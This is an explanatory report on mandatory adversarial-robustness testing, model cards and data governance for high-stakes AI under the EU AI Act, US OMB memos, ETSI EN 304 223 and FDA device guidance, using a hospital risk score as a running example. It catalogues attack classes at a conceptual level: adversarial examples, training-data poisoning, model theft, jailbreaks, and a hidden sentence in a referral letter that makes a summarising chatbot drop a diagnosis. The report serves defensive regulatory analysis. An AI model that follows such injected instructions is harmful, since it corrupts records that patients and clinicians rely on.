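# Mandatory adversarial-robustness testing and model cards for high-stakes AI

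## What are the three safeguards and how are they meant to work?

Adversarial-robustness testing, model documentation and data governance are three safeguards that regulators have required or proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where an error can injure people or affect their rights. An adversarial-robustness test measures how a system performs when someone deliberately chooses inputs, or tampers with data, to make it fail. A model card is a short, structured document that states a model's intended use, data, measured performance and limits. Data governance covers the rules and records for how an organisation collects, checks, protects and changes its data. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires versions of all three for systems it classes as high-risk. The United States has no equivalent general statute, and the safeguards appear there piecemeal, in instructions to federal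 agencies, medical-device reviewers' questions and purchasing contracts.

### A hospital risk score

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses the Care Assessment Needs score to sort the veterans in its care by medical risk. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, cite it as an example of a system that is both simple and high-stakes. It consists of logistic regressions, an old type of statistical model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each fact about a patient and converts the total into a probability.

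A hospital might use a score of this kind to decide which patients get a follow-up call from a nurse. An adversarial-robustness test would begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. A stranger on the internet probably cannot change the records, but a contractor who enters diagnosis codes can, and so can a clinic that gains money or attention when its patients look sicker. The tester would look for the fewest false entries that move a patient above the threshold for a call, and for entries that take a very ill patient off the list.

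The model card would state that the score ranks patients for follow-up and is unfit for uses such as refusing them an operation. It would give the source and age of the data and report how often the score misses people who later fall seriously ill, broken down by age, sex and race. Data governance covers who may edit the records that train the next version, whether a log keeps every change, who checks a new data source before it is added, and how the records are kept from leaking.

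A good result on one safeguard implies little about the others. A score with an excellent model card may still be easy to game, and a score that false entries can't change may have been trained on records that omit half the hospital's patients.

### Safety-critical and rights-critical uses

A use of AI is safety-critical if failure can injure or kill, as with a medical device or a vehicle. Rights-critical uses, such as hiring, benefits and policing, affect a person's legal rights or life chances. The hospital score is both, because a patient it wrongly ranks low may be harmed and may also lose access to care.

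The US government introduced "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI as an explicit pair of regulatory categories. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, to write minimum practices for government AI affecting people's rights or safety. OMB (2023) published a draft that November that labeled the two categories separately. The final memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined them. AI was rights-impacting when its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting when its output produced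 an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

The memo also listed uses that agencies had to presume were covered, unless their chief AI officer waived the presumption with a justification. Assessing medical risks and flagging patients for intervention were on both lists. The memo exempted no system for lacking technical complexity, so even a plain logistic regression could be covered.

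Friedler and Selbst trace the memo's origins from civil-rights work on "big data", which picked up in 2014, through the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper. The Blueprint's five principles include safe and effective systems and protection from algorithmic discrimination. This history is partly an insider's account, since Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo.

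The Trump administration's replacement memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced the two labels with a single category, "high-impact AI". Friedler and Selbst find that it covers largely the same systems, although election infrastructure and a range of education uses are no longer on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The EU's high-risk category also combines two groups of systems. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a system qualifies either through product-safety law, which covers medical devices, machinery and toys, or through a list of areas such as education, employment and law enforcement where it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights.

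### Attack, error and changed data

Even without an attack, a risk score can be inaccurate for some patients, or the data it receives may change. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images differ in format or presentation from the ones a model learned from. Machine-learning researchers call such a change a distribution shift. A model can also cause one itself. For example, a film recommender can gradually change what its users like, which changes its own future inputs.

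A tester estimates ordinary error by counting mistakes in a representative sample of patients, but an attacker chooses the input and looks for a case that fails. A score can therefore be right for 99 patients in 100 and still fail every time someone who understands it wants it to. Ordinary accuracy figures cannot rule this out, which is the main technical argument for a separate test.

In machine learning, "robustness" covers both accidents and attacks, but the AI Act separates them. Article 15(4) uses "robustness" for resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) uses "cybersecurity" for resilience against unauthorised people exploiting a system's vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues therefore place what engineers call adversarial robustness mostly under the Act's cybersecurity duty. As a result, a provider (the organisation that develops a system and puts it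 on the market) could report good "robustness" results without having simulated any attacks.

Regulators and standards bodies list attacks that fall into four broad classes.

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Changes the data that a finished model receives, often slightly, so that it gives a wrong output | A clinic adds false diagnosis codes to lift its patients up the list |
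| Poisoned data | Inserts or changes training records, or tampers with a ready-made component that the developer reuses | Someone edits old records so that the next version underrates one group of patients |
| Theft of a model or its data | Infers the model's workings, or facts about the people in its training data, often from its answers to queries | An outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the training set |
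| Malicious instructions | Writes text that a language model treats as a command | A sentence hidden in a referral letter makes a record-summarising chatbot leave out a diagnosis |

An altered input of the first kind is called an adversarial example. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest public catalogue of these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also grade attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker may only be able to send it queries and read the answers, which is more realistic for most outsiders. They do not cover ordinary inaccuracy.

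Official lists of security threats to AI overlap but are not identical. Article 15(5), in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, names poisoning of data and of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It does not name malicious instructions, though Nolte and colleagues think the cybersecurity duty covers "jailbreaks", prompts that get a language model to bypass its safety limits. For medical devices, a January 2025 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes data poisoning and the inversion or theft of models, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. OMB's 2024 memo included the manipulation of inputs among the risks of using AI and left the confidentiality of training data to other policies. A statement that a system "passed adversarial testing"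 therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks the tester tried. Red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and search for failures, is one way to try them.

### The model card and the technical file

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the model card and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Most of them worked at Google. Their complaint was that developers released models for medicine, hiring and policing with almost no account of where the models worked badly, so that the people affected discovered the errors first. They had in mind commercial face-recognition systems, whose disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women researchers documented only after release. Makers of electronic parts publish data sheets that show how a component behaves under different conditions, and the card borrows that habit.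 It runs to one or two pages and has nine parts:

1. Model details: who built it, when, which version, what type of model, under what licence.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users that the developers had in mind, and the uses they consider out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics: the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and any threshold at which a score becomes a decision.
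5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the reported results, and why the developers chose them.
6. Training data: the same for the data the model learned from, or a bare minimum where the details are secret.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each factor, and for factors in combination.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, risks to life or health, and steps taken to reduce harm.
9. Caveats and recommendations: whatever else a user should know, including groups absent from the tests.

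The seventh part matters most, because an average accuracy figure can hide high error rates for particular groups. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, Mitchell and colleagues broke the errors down by age and sex together. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it gave that label to people in the other groups.

None of the nine parts is specifically about resistance to attack. A developer could report it under metrics or caveats, but the outline doesn't list it. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found in *Model Cards Revisited* that ethics guidelines often recommend describing security measures, but actual cards rarely do so.

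Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses of model cards. A card does not require developers to reveal proprietary training methods, and its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

Others have since adapted the format for particular readers. The "model facts" label, for example, gives clinicians directions and warnings for a prediction tool. Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* that such formats leave patients out. They showed sample labels for two heart-related tools to 18 cardiovascular patients, who wanted more detail and outside evidence that the tools could be trusted, such as whether a regulator had cleared them.

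Technical documentation is the fuller file that a provider keeps for regulators, and most of it stays unpublished. This lets the provider describe its data sources, design choices and known weaknesses without revealing them to competitors or attackers, but the hospital and its patients never see the file. The AI Act treats technical documentation separately from the information given to deployers, the organisations that use a system. For instance, providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Those instructions are the nearest thing in the Act to a model card for a high-risk system. While the Act was still a draft, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) set out to combine model cards with technical documentation by mapping the draft's documentation duties onto four cards, which cover the use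 case, the data, the model and its operation.

### Degrees of legal force

"Required" can mean several things. A statute binds everyone within its scope, but some parts of it bind more strictly than others. Nolte and colleagues point out that the articles of the AI Act impose duties, while the preceding recitals explain the reasons for them and are not strictly binding.

Technical standards are formally voluntary, but under EU product law a provider who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has accepted, is legally presumed to comply. Since the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, much of what a provider must do will depend on these standards, which no parliament votes on.

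In principle, guidance has no such effect, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST report lacks the force of law. But guidance quickly becomes a requirement in practice when the agency that issues it also decides who may sell. In HLC's *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, lawyers who advise device makers report a dramatic increase in AI-specific security questions since the FDA's draft of January 2025. Some of these questions are about products that never connect to the internet and have a single USB port. A company that wants its device on the market will answer them even if the guidance is only a draft.

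A purchasing condition works through contracts. The OMB memos bind federal agencies and give the public no enforceable rights. But a companion memo on procurement, quoted by Friedler and Selbst, requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with the minimum practices. A vendor can refuse those terms, but it then loses the sale. In 2024, OMB encouraged agencies to demand red-teaming results when they bought generative AI, but did not require them to.

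The least binding measures are voluntary codes, such as the AI principles that IBM published in 2017 and Google in 2018. Researchers first suggested the model card as a voluntary measure too.

### From rule to deployed behaviour

The safeguards are meant to improve deployed behaviour, which is what a system does in real use. A rule does this through four steps: the provider or deployer obeys it, the test or document reveals something true, someone acts on that information, and the system in use changes.

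At the hospital, the vendor's test shows that three false diagnosis codes are enough to move a patient to the top of the list. An engineer then caps the influence of any one code, or the hospital starts checking unusual entries, and the trick stops working. Any step in this process can fail. The vendor may file nothing, or may test only attacks it knows the score will withstand. The hospital's buyer may never open the card. The vendor may fix the flaw in a new version while the hospital keeps running the old one. As an invented example, if each of four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time and failures were independent, all four would succeed only about 41 percent of the time. This is why high compliance alone is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

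A model card may also work before anyone else reads it, because a developer who has to publish results by group may look at them earlier and repair the model. Mitchell and colleagues hoped for this. Their other sample card compares two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version did much better. But users found the problem, and the developers repaired it, before the card existed. The case shows what a card could have exposed, but not whether having to publish one would have made the developers look for the problem.

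Regulators rely on an effect like this among less careful firms. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the Commission accepted that businesses already have reason to make their products work, but justified the legal duty by the need for "substandard operators" to improve.

The last step is the one that rules most often fail to require. OMB's 2025 memo is an exception. If an agency's high-impact AI performs below an appropriate level, the agency must have a plan to stop using the system until it fixes the problem, and must discontinue the system if it cannot adequately reduce the risk. But someone in the agency first has to notice that the system is failing.

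## What does the European Union require of high-risk AI?

The AI Act places most of its requirements on providers, who must meet most of them before a system goes on sale. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest.

### How a system becomes high-risk

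The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies AI systems as high-risk by use or by product, with a separate annex for each. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. For example, it lists software that filters job applications but not software that only books the interviews.

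Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessor. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the database entry. The public will see which exemption a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

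An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed there, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A of the annex, which include toys, lifts and medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, such as cars, trains and aircraft, and equivalent requirements take effect only once they are added to the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

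The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that shortens the wait for a lift would normally be excluded, but it would qualify if a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

The hospital risk score could count as high-risk either as medical-device software or, if the hospital used it to triage emergency patients, under Annex III. The route affects when the duties start, who checks the system and how much the public can read about it.

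### Risk management and testing

Article 9 comes first in practice because the other duties draw on it. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Some risk will remain even in a system that meets every other requirement, and the provider must judge whether that risk is acceptable.

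Testing is a compulsory part of this process. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" the provider defined beforehand. The tests must show that the system performs consistently for its purpose and complies with the other requirements in the same section of the Act. That section includes Article 15, on robustness and cybersecurity, so some of the testing ought to cover attacks.

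Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from running the test and then choosing a pass mark that the system meets. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and Article 9 requires only that it be appropriate to the system's purpose. The vendor of the hospital score might decide that an attacker who changes two diagnosis codes should be able to push no more than 5 percent of patients over its cutoff, while another vendor might allow 40 percent.

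The AI Act also does not specify what kind of test to run on high-risk systems. The phrase "adversarial testing" appears in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, but not in Article 9 or 15. A provider of hiring software could therefore argue that a code review and a check of its access controls were enough. That argument would be weak for a system whose inputs strangers can choose, but the wording does not plainly exclude it.

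Article 10 adds quality criteria for the data used in training and testing.

### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it current. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation starts with a general description of the system's purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, and the other hardware and software it interacts with. Later entries cover the design, data, risk management process and plan for monitoring the system after sale.

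Two neighbouring entries are most relevant to attacks. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the entry on testing requires providers to document their testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and the test logs and reports, which the people responsible must date and sign. The next entry, on security, covers only the "cybersecurity measures put in place". Providers must include reports of any simulated attacks in the testing entry, but a provider that has run none could still complete the security entry by listing its defences, without saying whether anyone has tried to get past them.

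Smaller companies may submit a simplified version of the file, on a Commission form that assessment bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option, previously limited to small and medium-sized firms, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The Commission must also publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already written a guide to structuring and retaining the whole file, as part of its pilot of the Act with companies.

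The file is for the authorities. A public body that enforces equality law, for example, can obtain the file if its work requires it, but under the Omnibus the request goes through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.

### Instructions for use, and what the public sees

Article 13 requires a separate document for deployers, with instructions covering the system's purpose, its limits, foreseeable misuse that could create risks, and how people should oversee and maintain the system. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include information on how the system performs for particular groups.

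Article 15 requires providers to declare only accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the levels of robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested and validated the system, along with any known circumstances that could change any of the three levels. This may be the most useful provision in the Act for a hospital buying a risk score. If the vendor takes it seriously, the hospital learns how often the score was right and how often false codes made it wrong. But a "level of cybersecurity" has no units, unlike accuracy, and Article 13 does not require the vendor to list the attacks it tried, so a vendor might report only that the level is "high".

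Some of these instructions will be public, because providers of most Annex III systems must register each system in the EU database and include an electronic copy of its instructions.

| Document | What it contains about attacks | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Test reports and a description of security measures | Authorities, and an outside assessor if there is one |
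| Instructions for use | Tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity | Deployers, and the public for most Annex III systems |
| Declaration of conformity | The provider's statement that the system complies, without results | Authorities, and the public for most Annex III systems |
| Rest of the database entry | Nothing specific; it describes the purpose, inputs and basic logic | The public, for most Annex III systems |

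Public access has large gaps. Systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a closed part of the database, and critical-infrastructure systems in national registers. Annex I products do not have to be registered, so a patient could look up a benefits agency's eligibility tool but not the AI in a scanner. Only the authorities and assessors have a right under these articles to see the test reports, so a reader of the public instructions has to take the stated levels on trust.

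### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed and developed so that they "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(5) requires technical measures, "where appropriate", against a list of attacks ranging from poisoned training data to "model flaws".

The list is open-ended, and its last item, "model flaws", is obscure. Nolte and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers have no established concept of a model flaw. In ordinary software a flaw is a coding mistake, but the other attacks on the list work against models that contain no mistakes. They suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. To decide whether a weakness is specific to AI, they propose imagining the model replaced with fixed rules written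 by people and checking whether the weakness disappears. By that test, a stolen administrator password is an ordinary security problem, while an image that fools a classifier after a few pixels are changed is an AI-specific one.

Article 8 requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art when deciding what is "appropriate", and Article 9 allows some residual risk. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults, while Article 15(5) requires only that they be "resilient" to attacks, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the standard for attacks is slightly lower. They think this is defensible because providers have more control over their own errors than over attackers who keep changing their methods. No court has tested this reading. If it is right, the Act is slightly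 more lenient on the failures that adversarial-robustness tests are designed to find.

The word "consistently" is no clearer. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance, so a system that scores 85 percent every month would be more consistent than one that swings between 75 and 95 percent with the same average. But some variation is unavoidable, and the Act does not say how much is too much. Resilience to attack raises a further problem because it can fall when someone publishes a better attack, even if the system has not changed.

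The choice of metric can also change the result. Researchers often measure robustness as the gap between a model's accuracy on clean data and its accuracy on altered data, with a smaller gap counting as greater robustness. Suppose that 5 percent of a hospital's patients will become seriously ill. A model that labels every patient low-risk is right 95 percent of the time, and no false diagnosis code can change its answer. The gap is zero, even though the model misses every patient who will become seriously ill. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could pick flattering metrics, as researchers have already shown for measures of fairness. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but providers do not have to wait for them or use them.

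The Act also regulates whole systems, while most technical research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, from the training data to the interface, and then of the whole system. This is sensible because a model that resists every attack in the laboratory offers little protection if anyone can change a clinic's records through a flaw in its login page.

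The AI Act distinguishes robustness, meaning resistance to accidents, from cybersecurity, meaning resistance to attacks. The Commission's first draft of the Act separated the two. The 2019 ethics guidelines behind the Act and the Commission's 2020 white paper had both counted resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness", and recital 27 of the final text still does. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 draws the line differently and counts accidental causes as cyber threats. This difference matters in practice because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can stand in for compliance with the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers that duty.

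The Omnibus added a similar shortcut to the AI Act. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the recitals, this applies only as far as the provider's declaration under that law covers those requirements. Much will depend on whether the people checking these declarations consider adversarial examples and poisoned data or only passwords and software updates.

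The Act requires testing, under Article 9, and requires the provider to record and report a level of resilience. The Act's requirement for the system itself is closer to a design aim than to a result, since no article sets a pass mark or the strength of attack a system must survive. A regulator could still find a system's resilience inappropriate for its purpose, but would have to argue the case without a numerical threshold.

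### Who checks compliance

For most Annex III systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. *Article 43*, as published on the European Commission's page, prescribes "internal control" for all of them except biometrics. The provider verifies that its quality management complies, checks its technical file against the requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company has to see the robustness test before the system is used to rank job applicants or assess benefit claims.

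Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are subject to a stricter rule. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's substitute common specifications. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

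Manufacturers of Annex I products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI requirements added to it. The Omnibus made clear that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the sector's law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can self-assess, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where sector law already gives equal protection, so that particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 can be limited for those products.

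An outside assessment can go much deeper than a self-assessment. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can obtain access to the trained model, including its parameters, which would allow a white-box attack, the most thorough kind. These powers are the Act's clearest route to an independent robustness test before sale, but they do not cover the hiring, credit and benefits tools listed in Annex III.

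Article 43 lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III areas, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors. Until it does, outside scrutiny of those systems comes after sale, from market surveillance authorities that can demand the file and impose fines. The 2024 Act caps fines for breaching a provider's main duties at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

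A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, including those that occur as a model continues to learn in use. A hospital's scoring model can therefore retrain every month without a new assessment if it stays within the bounds its provider described in advance, even if one month's data contains poisoned records. The provider would still have to catch the problem through its own monitoring.

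### The 2026 delay

The Digital Omnibus became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk requirements were due to apply. The requirements now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Act applies to systems already on the market by the start date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Under the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model may keep selling units of the same design with no new obligations. A hiring tool whose first customer signs up in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Article 15. However, systems that public authorities will use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

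In the recitals, the legislators give mostly practical reasons for waiting. The technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were all behind schedule. They argue that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs sharply and led to different interpretations in different countries. The argument is strong for Article 15, because without a standard, providers can only guess what "appropriate" and "consistently" mean, and 27 national regulators might each guess differently.

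The argument is weaker for the other duties. Annex IV already lists the contents of the technical file in detail, and a provider can define a threshold and run a test without a European standard. Companies had also known about the August 2026 date for two years. The people whom these systems rank and assess will go without the protections for another sixteen months, although the Omnibus's stated aim is simplification "without reducing the level of protection".

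The delay does more harm than it appears to, because the 2024 Act exempts older designs and a later start date lets more of them qualify. The delay also gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Providers might avoid the repairs that a robustness test is supposed to prompt, if they fear that a thorough fix would count as a significant change and end the exemption. No one knows how common this will be, and some vendors redesign their products so often that the exemption will be worth little to them.

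### The missing standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, to write the Act's harmonised standards, including those on robustness and cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues note that the deadline was 30 April 2025. The drafters covered accuracy and robustness in prEN 18229-2 and cybersecurity in prEN 18282. In July 2026, the European Union was still citing "the delayed availability of standards" as a reason to postpone the law.

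Nolte and colleagues argue that the standards and the Commission's guidelines should explain how to choose an accuracy measure, especially one that will later be used to measure robustness, and how much variation still counts as consistent performance. They also call for a definition of model flaws and a procedure providers can use to find weaknesses specific to AI. A standard that did all this could make Article 15 specific enough for testers to apply. One that only required providers to "consider" adversarial examples would add little to the law, but companies that followed it would still enjoy a legal presumption of compliance.

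The new start dates don't depend on whether the standards exist. The recitals urge the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but the duties begin in December 2027 regardless. If neither standards nor common specifications existed by then, providers of biometric systems would lose the option of self-assessment. Providers of hiring or credit tools would keep that option and assess themselves against the text of the law alone.

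### The ETSI baseline

One European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, is already complete. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it in December 2025. The standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK.

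ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models and data. It covers AI systems, including generative ones, but excludes those built purely for academic research. Each principle has numbered provisions, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

It is more direct about attacks than the AI Act. A single provision requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, which Article 15 treats separately. Both must also analyse the threats to their systems. Developers must test the security of every model or system before release, and operators must test again before deployment. Anyone who plans to use a model that someone else has released must re-run the evaluations on it. The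 hospital would therefore have to test the risk score itself, with the vendor's support, whereas the AI Act leaves testing before sale to the provider.

Some important measures are worded with the softer "should", so a company could leave them all out and still claim to meet the requirements. Testers *should* be independent. Developers *should* share their findings with operators and treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests. Threat models *should* address data poisoning and attempts to extract facts about the training data.

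The documentation provisions also mix requirements with recommendations. The standard requires developers to keep an audit trail of the system's design. If they train on public data, they must also record where it came from, because poisoning may be discovered only after training, if at all. The standard recommends recording at least the source of each item, such as a web page's address, and the date of collection, so that developers who learn of a poisoned site can check whether they used its data. It also recommends that the documents cover the system's limits, intended scope and possible failures, and that operators receive a copy. Like Article 15, the standard sets no attack strength or pass mark. It also lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk.

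EN 304 223 has little legal weight. National standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards by 30 September 2026. This makes it a national standard across Europe, but companies are not obliged to follow it. ETSI cites the AI Act only as background reading, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. A provider that follows the standard therefore gains no presumption that it complies with Article 15, although the records would be useful evidence if a regulator asked what it had done about attacks. A hospital that wants more than that before December 2027 can write the standard into its purchasing contract, preferably after changing each "should" to "shall".

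## What do regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft ask for?

Companies need a regulator's approval to sell most AI medical devices, and in Europe they also need it for cars and aircraft. The approving authority can therefore press for tests that no statute mentions. Medical-device regulators have started to ask about attacks on AI models, although their binding rules still deal mainly with ordinary software security. Vehicle and aviation regulators wrote their security rules for attackers who interfere with a machine's electronics, rather than those who mislead its AI by, for example, putting a sticker on a road sign.

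### What US law requires of device makers

The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, Congress has excluded administrative software, patient records and some tools that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. A simple hospital risk score might be exempt for this reason. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through the "510(k)" route, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

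The main binding rule on attacks is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker could exploit. The maker must have processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must also send the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale.

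Section 524B does not mention AI and sets no test or pass mark. Its wording is broad enough to cover a doctored scan that fools a diagnostic model, but a company could easily read it as covering only passwords, encryption and updates.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final but non-binding guidance from February 2026, explains how to meet the section. It replaced a version from June 2025. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency reissued the guidance to match its new quality-system regulation. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the guidance recommends extensive security testing, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

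*Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compares ten official documents from the United States, Korea and the EU. It concludes that a company has to follow the relevant guidance to get a device approved in any of the three, as HLC's lawyers found with the FDA. Jung prepares applications for approval professionally. But this pressure works only on companies that need the agency's approval, so it doesn't affect a company whose device was cleared in 2019 and that has no plans to change it.

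### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's most specific statement on attacks against AI is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft marked "Not for Implementation" on every page. It lists seven risks that an attacker could create or worsen: data poisoning, theft or reconstruction of a model, model evasion (the FDA's term for attacks with adversarial examples), data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift.

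Overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely and copes badly with new cases, usually happens with no attacker involved, as do bias and drift. The FDA lists all three because someone could also cause them on purpose, for example by shifting a device's input data slightly over time. A hospital that saw its model slowly getting worse would probably blame a new scanner or a change in its patients rather than an attack.

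The draft is weaker on tests than on threats. It recommends that the maker explain how its security testing addresses the risks associated with the model, and names penetration testing and "fuzz" testing as a minimum. Fuzz testing feeds malformed inputs to software to see whether it fails. Neither test necessarily involves an adversarial example. A doctored chest X-ray is a well-formed image file, and the attacker may not have to break into anything if the hospital accepts scans from outside clinics. A company could pass both tests and still not know how many pixels someone has to change to hide a tumour. A reviewer could ask for more testing because these two tests do not address model evasion, which the draft itself lists as a threat.

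To defend against evasion, the FDA suggests checking inputs strictly and using adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. It warns that adversarial training can reduce a model's accuracy and expects makers to explain how they handled the trade-off. This is sensible because a device that resists rare attacks but misses more tumours in ordinary use could be worse for patients.

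The draft also covers data governance. It suggests guarding against poisoning by validating and authenticating data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that nobody has changed a set of scans since the company stored it, but not that the scans were genuine when they arrived.

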